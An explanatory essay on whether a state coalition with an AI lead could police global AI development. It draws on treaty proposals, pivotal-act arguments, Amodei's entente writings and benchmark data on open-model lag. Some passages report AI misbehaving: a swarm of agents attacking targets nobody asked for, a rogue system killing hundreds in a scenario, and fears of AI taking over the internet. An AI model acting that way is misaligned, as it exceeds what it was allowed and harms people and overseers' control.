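# Could a small coalition with the most advanced AI police the world's AI development?

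## What would it mean for a small coalition to police the world?

A small coalition policing the world would restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without the consent of most other states. It could be one state, or a few states and the AI companies under their authority. Its main asset would be its capability lead, the gap between its best AI and anyone else's. Writers usually measure this lead by how many months a follower would need to close the gap. Many proposals for restricting advanced AI rely on a treaty that nearly every state would eventually join, but some writers think a large enough lead would make such wide agreement unnecessary.

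*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way the need for such policing could arise. In its scenario, AI systems do much of the work of AI research by the late 2020s, and the United States and China have each launched a national AI project. A rogue system then takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people, and alarmed governments agree to limit or stop the training of larger systems. If only two or three governments agreed, and they had the best AI, the outsiders would be every state, company or group that they wanted to restrain and that had not joined them. Some outsiders will doubt the danger, and others may accept it but still suspect that the rule exists to keep them behind.

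If the coalition only stopped its own AI development, it would gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years. To gain more time, the coalition would have to enforce its rules on people who never agreed to them.

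### Detecting, deterring and disabling

Policing AI development means detecting forbidden projects, deterring outsiders from starting them, and disabling the projects that go ahead anyway.

Detection succeeds if the coalition learns of a project while it can still act, and knows with some confidence what the project is for. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a study of technologies that could wreck civilization, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that the feasibility of intercepting a dangerous act depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look from outside much like one serving chatbots to paying customers. A treaty can oblige its members to admit inspectors who can tell the difference,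 but it doesn't bind outsiders who haven't signed it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run undetectable projects.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that deterrence requires states to believe that others will detect a violation and that consequences will follow. It also seems to require states outside the coalition to believe that they will be spared if they comply, since a government that expects to lose its independence either way has little reason to comply. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine foreign governments' fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival.

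Disabling a project means stopping it before it finishes and keeping it stopped. How long it stays stopped depends on what the outsider has left to rebuild with. Scher and colleagues propose a plan that leaves existing chips in place, and they concede that a state that broke the rules under it might move quickly. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, the same state might need a decade or more.

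The coalition would have to notice an outside project, decide what to do, and act before the project finishes its model. Suppose that a project needs twelve months from its first visible sign to a finished model. If the coalition takes seven months to notice and three to decide, it has two months left to act. Better AI might shorten each of these delays, but it might also shorten the outsider's twelve months.

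### Why one missed project can matter

Ordinary law enforcement doesn't have to catch every offender. Bostrom observes that a state can punish polluters after the fact, and that little harm follows if a few escape. He then imagines that five moderately skilled people could build one crude nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would be much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years.

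A coalition that is likely to stop any one forbidden project can still be unlikely to stop all of them. If twenty outsiders each start a project and the coalition has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, assuming the cases are independent. Raising the success rate to 99 per cent increases that chance only to about 82 per cent.

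It is disputed whether AI poses the same kind of danger as the pathogen. Bostrom mentions AI as one possible source of such a danger and treats his general hypothesis as an open question. Scher and colleagues are more certain. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they hold that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They also doubt that defences would keep up, because AI able to attack computer networks could arrive before anyone had secured all the networks worth attacking. If they are wrong about defence, a coalition with better AI could tolerate a few failures, and its task would be much easier.

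The coalition may also have to police more kinds of AI system than it first appears. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to build a system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Under this definition, a model whose most dangerous ability is excellent AI research would count.

### How strong a lead does policing need?

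Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder dominate the world. Patell and Guest use a more recent definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide this. The advantage needed also depends on the competition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

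Such a victor might set up what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic or dictatorial world government would be one example, but Bostrom also allows for a moral code so widely shared and enforced that the world acts as one. He suggests that an actor with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by preventing others from catching up, especially in technologies that affect its security.

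Most leads in AI would not let a coalition police the world. A country whose companies merely have better products earns more money and can refuse to sell to people it dislikes. Military superiority is a stronger position, but it can still be limited. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a United States that could win a war against China and its partners but would suffer sizable losses, or that bargains from strength but still has to compromise. Only the largest leads would let the leader impose terms on everyone without unacceptable losses. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for what it calls a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability must be extremely rapid, because gradual gains would leave other states time to keep pace. It must also undermine nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation.

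To police the world's AI development, the coalition needs more than better products. It needs intelligence services that can find a concealed site, threats that outsiders believe, and a way to reach a project whose owners want to protect it. It may not need power over everything else. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the power to stabilize the world need not include the power to make states cooperate on other issues. He adds that, in theory, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on the rest in a dire emergency. He leaves aside whether this would be legitimate.

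Mateusz doubts that being much more powerful would be enough for a coalition to police the world, and cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The comparison is only partly apt, because those wars were attempts to change a government or keep a favoured side in power, which is a larger task than closing a particular kind of computing facility. But if the facilities must stay closed for decades, the coalition has to know what the country's chip factories, power stations and computer scientists are doing year after year to be sure it is not rebuilding. That means supervising a good part of the country's industry.

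### What an outsider needs

An outsider that wants to build an advanced model from scratch needs computing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips. Training uses that compute to set the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Running the model, called inference, uses those weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Barnett says training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes only a few.

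It is hard to get that many chips without being noticed. A few factories make nearly all high-end chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. The outsider also needs a lot of electricity, which can reveal a site, and people who know how to do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to contribute at the frontier.

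Their draft agreement contains one possible rule based on these facts. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, took roughly four times that many calculations. The agreement would also ban clusters larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

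Limits on large clusters become less effective as AI methods improve. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips today and nothing else changes, about 120 chips would be enough after four years at the low estimate, and three would be enough after two years at the high estimate. This range is too wide to say with confidence how long a rule about large clusters would keep covering the right projects.

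An outsider can also skip training by obtaining someone else's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a spy may be able to steal those of a closed one. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers cannot prevent theft by well-resourced actors, competitors may always catch up this way, provided they are skilled enough to use and improve the model. The coalition also cannot rely on an owner's promise to delete a model. Training leaves copies on many machines, with more saved along the way, and Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem.

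Once a dangerous model exists, the coalition may therefore have to look for any room with a few good chips in it, rather than for a large industrial site. If the model can do AI research, its holder can also keep improving the methods just by running it. This is why Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, wants to stop such models before anyone, including the leading states, trains them. A coalition that relies on its lead to police others cannot easily follow that advice. If its lead comes from models of the forbidden kind, it has to keep the models that outsiders would gain most by stealing.

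### Three kinds of outsider

A nuclear-armed rival is the hardest to restrain. China is the obvious case. It has its own AI companies and researchers, and like any military power it has sites it would not willingly open to foreigners. Force is dangerous against a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. Patell and Guest note that a decisive strategic advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. A raid on a data centre is much smaller than a nuclear attack, but the coalition would have to guess how far the other side would escalate.

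A weaker state has no such protection unless a nuclear-armed ally extends it. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few holdouts, although they could still defeat the effort if they have enough untracked chips. Researchers barred from working elsewhere could also move there. The coalition could even end up coercing a democracy for following its own laws. Bostrom imagines a well-governed country that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy, and he compares the danger it poses to others to that of a failed state that harbours pirates.

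The main difficulty in policing a company or a hidden group is finding it. A group with stolen weights might need fewer than the sixteen chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Once the group or company is found, the local police can seize its machines if the local government is willing. Most companies want to make money, so the threat of losing their chips or customers should influence them. Bostrom worries about the few people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, and who would not be deterred by certain capture.

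These categories overlap in practice. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, surpassed human players at the game of Go, Chinese military analysts treated the private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power. The coalition would probably see a leading Chinese company as an extension of the Chinese state. Whoever owned the company, its data centre would be in a country with nuclear weapons.

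## Why do some think a large lead makes a large coalition unnecessary?

Some writers expect AI agreements to be slow to negotiate and tempting to break, so they conclude that the leader should not wait for outsiders to consent. Their argument has four steps.

1. A small coalition can gain a large capability lead and keep it long enough to use it. Whether it can depends on how large the leads are today, how fast followers close them, and whether a lead could grow instead of shrinking.
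2. The lead turns into better surveillance, stronger cyberattack and military superiority. The test is whether the coalition could find hidden AI projects, and whether it could stop them with cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes.
3. The coalition can use this superiority to stop outside projects at a cost it is willing to bear. That depends on how far control of chips, models and trade would go, on whether the coalition could coerce states that have nuclear weapons, and on what rivals would do before the lead became decisive. Earlier cases of one state holding a commanding lead are evidence here too.
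4. The coalition therefore does not need the consent of most states. Even if it could manage without them, it would have to answer who gave it the right to do this, and who would control the enforcers.

The practical conclusion holds only if all the claims before it are true. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that the lead lasts, 80 per cent that a lasting lead produces superiority, and 80 per cent that the coalition could then accept the consequences of using that superiority. They should put the chance of all three at about 51 per cent.

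A coalition that can do without most states still needs a few of them. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traces the American advantage in compute partly to firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If the government of one of those countries let its firms sell freely outside the coalition, the lead would be much harder to keep. The smallest workable coalition is probably the United States plus the few countries that make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines.

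### Why police in advance at all?

Bostrom gave the most general reason for wanting this kind of policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good for humanity or a mixed blessing, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, the world will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

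That condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, especially when states believe their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a destructive technology.

Bostrom doubts that slowing technology or changing people's motives would generally be enough. He puts more weight on extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could send a drone or the police. Global governance is needed separately because some dangers come from states.

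Bostrom says one dominant superpower could provide such governance, but he doesn't urge any country to try it. He warns that powerful surveillance and a body able to impose its will on any nation could do great harm, and he thinks the less probable the hypothesis is, the weaker the reason to accept them. His paper therefore supports the need for policing much more than it supports using an AI lead to provide it. He doesn't estimate how large a lead would be enough.

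### One decisive act

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a quicker use for a lead. He argued that a careful developer could not save the world just by declining to build dangerous AI, because computing hardware is everywhere and researchers keep improving the methods. He guessed that two years after one actor gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He therefore thought the leader would have to use its AI, while it was still alone or nearly so, to carry out a "pivotal act", one very large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

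His usual example was to burn all GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing, with tiny machines that would hunt them down. He said that he did not advocate this and that it would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He meant it as a placeholder to convey roughly how much power an adequate act would need, without committing himself to one of the acts he had in mind, all of which he considered politically unmentionable.

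A coalition might need a lead of only six months to carry out a pivotal act, if it acted in time, whereas permanent policing would require it to stay ahead for decades while it inspected the world's data centres. But its AI would have to be capable enough to find advanced chips in every country, including those in military sites, and destroy them faster than their owners could respond. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could act on this scale could also kill everyone if its developers had failed to align it, meaning to give it the aims they intended. He knew of no effective pivotal act that an AI limited enough to be safe could perform.

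The effects would also have to last, so the act would have to extend to the chip factories or leave a monitoring system in place.

Yudkowsky has since abandoned the idea of a small coalition and campaigned for an international ban, and Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement at his institute. He still accepted the use of force. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that the states in an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even in a country that had not signed. Critics of pivotal acts object mainly to one developer making such a decision for everybody, an objection that is weaker against a broad alliance of governments.

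### An offer to the losers

A pivotal act would leave outsiders no choice, but other advocates of a lead want outsiders to agree to the coalition's terms once the lead has made refusal unattractive. This plan still relies on an implicit threat of force, since outsiders have to believe that they would do worse by holding out. It could work on a government, which can agree to close a data centre and police its own companies, but not on a hidden group with stolen weights, because the coalition cannot negotiate with it.

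In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for bargaining from a lead. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing decades of military research into a few years. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

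The 1991 Gulf War supports the claim that an army with better technology can win battles with few losses, but it is weaker evidence about policing. After the US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, it still did not know which weapons programmes Iraq had, and United Nations inspectors spent much of the 1990s trying to find out.

Aschenbrenner considered an early treaty on superintelligence fanciful. A government that took the technology seriously enough to sign would also understand that falling a few months behind might leave it behind for good. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He therefore wanted an alliance of democracies to get clearly ahead first, by perhaps two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits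 with them, if they accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules for its safety. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear technology and, in his view, ultimately rested on American military power.

This offer is hard to time. If the rival learns that it is losing while it can still act, it may prefer to attack, and Aschenbrenner himself expected the temptation to strike first to be tremendous. He saw the offer partly as a way to prevent a last desperate sabotage attempt. If the rival learns only when it is helpless, it has little to bargain with. The winner's promise not to interfere is also least believable when its lead is greatest, because only its own restraint would then make it keep the promise.

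He also suggested using part of the lead for safety. A developer two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control and still be 18 months ahead, if its competitors kept the same pace. A developer with a two-month lead could hardly stop at all.

### Amodei's entente and its revisions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer more and more countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for their support, until its worst adversaries were isolated and would gain more by giving up than by continuing to compete. Amodei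 thought even a temporary advantage might be enough, since the coalition might be able to turn it into a durable one. On this plan, the lead eventually produces a large coalition, so the founders don't have to assemble one first.

Anthropic repeated the core of the idea in its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, saying that democracies must lead in AI and that governing the supply chain was part of doing so. In its *2028* paper, published in May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best. It thought the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and the distillation of American models.

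In the paper's favourable scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the major advances that American laboratories release in 2028. The lead deters aggression, draws in partners and gives Washington leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Such a lead falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, and the paper says that the word "race" can mislead because there may be no point at which one side conclusively wins. The paper also doesn't specify what China would have to agree to. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence in its own beliefs.

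Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), made a much stronger claim about a lead in war. He imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and other tasks. A country three years behind, he wrote, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He gave no calculation to show that a three-year lead would create such a large gap. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later Amodei essay, asked how an advantage in models becomes military domination when somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. AI might eventually speed up all of those jobs, but it would have to do so before the follower acquired similar AI.

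The coalition in the June essay is gentler than the military comparison suggests. Members keep full authority over their own affairs, but they must reject AI-powered repression. They share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and says that if it doesn't, democracies will at least be best placed to contain and outcompete the remaining repressive governments. He wants police and intelligence agencies to work together against terrorists who misuse AI, but his list of the coalition's tasks does not include finding and disabling another state's AI project.

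By September Amodei wanted to use the lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

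*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's essay as saying that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argued that if they slowed any further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would risk losing control of their AI, and even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

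Amodei's proposals for protecting the lead all aimed to deny China access to technology. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorized distillation and better security at AI companies. Such measures can cripple a project that depends on American technology, but they have much less effect on one that already has its chips. China's commerce ministry took even these measures as proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony.

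Under this plan, the coalition can use each month of its lead only once. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Yet his company had estimated in May that the lead was at least several months. If it is eight months, the coalition cannot slow down for a year and stay ahead unless its lead grows first or China slows down too. And if the coalition used all eight months for its own caution, it would have no lead left to restrain anyone else.

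Amodei has since put more weight on China's agreement. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wanted to keep export controls while pursuing coordination with Beijing, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. On 6 December he said that the American industry should not pause alone but could join a global pause that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but that the United States should try anyway, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

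The entente's proponent wants the outsider with the most capable AI to consent to a full pause, so he does not seem to expect a lead alone to make one safe. He still expects the lead to give the coalition time and a better bargaining position, and he would withhold chips without China's permission. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as he says, governance cannot be limited to one coalition of democracies.

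### Racing without expecting to win

Many people want a lead in AI but have no detailed plan for using it. In a September 2025 analysis of the main views about advanced AI, Alex Amadori and colleagues call one such outlook the "dominance doctrine". Its holders believe that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, which gives them a strong reason to try to be first. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until the leader's systems can overcome any rival's defences.

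Amadori and colleagues point out that people who hold the doctrine are not confident of winning. Suppose a government thinks it has one chance in three of winning the race, and that it will lose its independence if a rival wins. It may still prefer to race, because it thinks standing aside would give it no chance at all. Support for racing is therefore poor evidence that the racers believe a small coalition could police the world. Some of them might gladly accept a treaty if they thought others would keep it.

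The doctrine also works against whoever is ahead. A Chinese official who accepts it has the same reason to race as an American one. If China is losing, the official also has a reason to sabotage the American project before it succeeds.

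## How large are the leads today, and how fast do followers close them?

The best public evidence about leads comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

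These numbers depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but 93 days behind by 3 December because Moonshot had released nothing better. A follower's lag grows between its releases and drops with each new one.

Hacking skill probably matters more for policing than a general score, and the lead in hacking seems to be longer. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put open models six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score it at 160, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. The best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some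 of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, that summer. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated break-in to a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. That longer test is closer to what a coalition would want its AI to do, although the simulated network had no active defenders. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also put GLM-5.2's hacking skills level with those of a model four months older.

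### A gap without a clear trend

The gap has moved up and down since 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the lag was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. In *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 piece in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cut the general gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

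A single release can change the estimated gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, nearly ten months, at December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap only a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The estimate also depends on the test used. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, ranked V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, and this suggests a gap of seven months rather than nearly ten.

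Public tests may also make followers look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on the public sets but eight to ten months on the secret ones. If the secret sets are the better guide, the coalition's lead is about twice as long as the headline figures suggest.

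A lead of a few months can be a modest difference in ability. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that they lag closed models by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. With that lead, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so if it can do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the best open model can do one that takes about seven. Mozilla also estimated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but such forecasts have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted the day an open model would reach the frontier. On that day, Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

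### What the months leave out

These figures compare models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If an American company used a model internally for three months before selling it, a public gap of three months would be an actual gap of six. Chinese companies can hold models back too, and the comparisons include only Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so they give a minimum for China's capability.

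A lead in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, while China had 15 per cent. If both countries ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one.

This advantage in compute probably matters most for lasting policing. The coalition would have to read satellite images, sift intercepted messages and probe foreign networks every day for years, and running more copies of its AI would make each of those jobs easier. A follower can imitate a model within months, but copying a chip factory takes longer. Unreleased models would matter more for a single surprise operation, where a short period of exclusive use might be enough.

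How widely ordinary people use AI matters much less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that the United States ranked twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025. A country can police others even if few of its people use chatbots, but its intelligence agencies and armed forces have to use the best models. A company's lead doesn't help them until they have access to its models and have learned to rely on them.

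### How followers catch up

A follower starts out knowing that something works. The leader may have tried many approaches before one succeeded, and the follower can skip most of the failures, especially if researchers have published the method. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. Lambert credits DeepSeek with turning to reasoning models extremely quickly, and Moonshot with doing well what the whole industry already knew how to do.

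People also carry knowledge between companies. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. If the past decade's trend continued, China would have twice as many by 2028. With these researchers, Chinese organisations can keep the lead short without stealing anything.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves the follower more work. In a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how such academic experiments became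 ordinary industrial practice. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers have also trained models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say that, to avoid detection, the companies spread their requests over many providers, used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations",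 and ran software that switched to another route when one closed.

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is closer to their view. Just Security quotes him calling theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

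The answer affects how much a coalition could extend its lead. Cutting off distillation would set Chinese companies back a long way if Washington is right, but only slow them somewhat if the others are right. The volume of text doesn't settle the matter. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of a frontier model's training data, but a few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems can be far more useful than the same amount of ordinary text. Reuters also reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can therefore keep a company close behind a leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

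Distillation is also hard to stop, because a company that sells answers to millions of customers has to pick out the few who are collecting them as training material. The American government promised in the spring to fight the practice, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

Once any follower releases its model's weights, everyone else can catch up with it for free. Moonshot's release in November gave Kimi K3.1 Pro to every government, company and criminal group with the machines to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. A hidden group without its own researchers would lag the frontier by as long as these publicly available models do, which depends on decisions by companies such as Moonshot and Amazon.

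Followers can shorten the lead by stealing methods, which saves them some research. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, a case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stealing a model's weights removes the lead in that model at once, even if the owner never released it. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it, so public comparisons would not reveal the theft, and a coalition could still believe it was six months ahead after losing its lead.

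### Using a lead before it closes

If the coalition has a seven-month lead in hacking and needs three months to turn a new model into tools its agencies trust, it has four months of exclusive use. If the model existed privately for three months before its release, the exclusive period grows to seven months. Either period might be long enough for one operation against a few known sites, but is much too short for a campaign that has to find projects around the world, stop them and check for years that they have not restarted.

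The coalition would keep improving its own models during such a campaign, so it could stay seven months ahead. That would help where the two sides compete directly, as when one side's AI attacks a network and the other's defends it. But having better AI would not by itself keep outsiders from building one that could cause a catastrophe. The coalition would have to stop them within seven months of being able to build such an AI itself, unless AI-driven research widened its lead.

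Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly followers catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too good at cyberattack for general release, and gave it to selected organisations first so that they could strengthen their defences. The next month Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By the autumn anyone could download GLM-5.3. In late October, Lambert judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, although it scores slightly lower on Epoch's index.

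The defenders had not finished by then. October brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people called it "Black October", and Lambert expected the number to take a long time to level off. He still thought many people had exaggerated the danger, and that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world more or less fine, though he became less sure that "fine" was the right word.

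A coalition attacking data centres would have an easier job in one respect, because an attacker may need only one open flaw, while defenders need thousands of owners to install updates. But using a lead can also help followers. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, a weaker model, could find flaws in Firefox from security fixes its developers had published but not yet shipped, and build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

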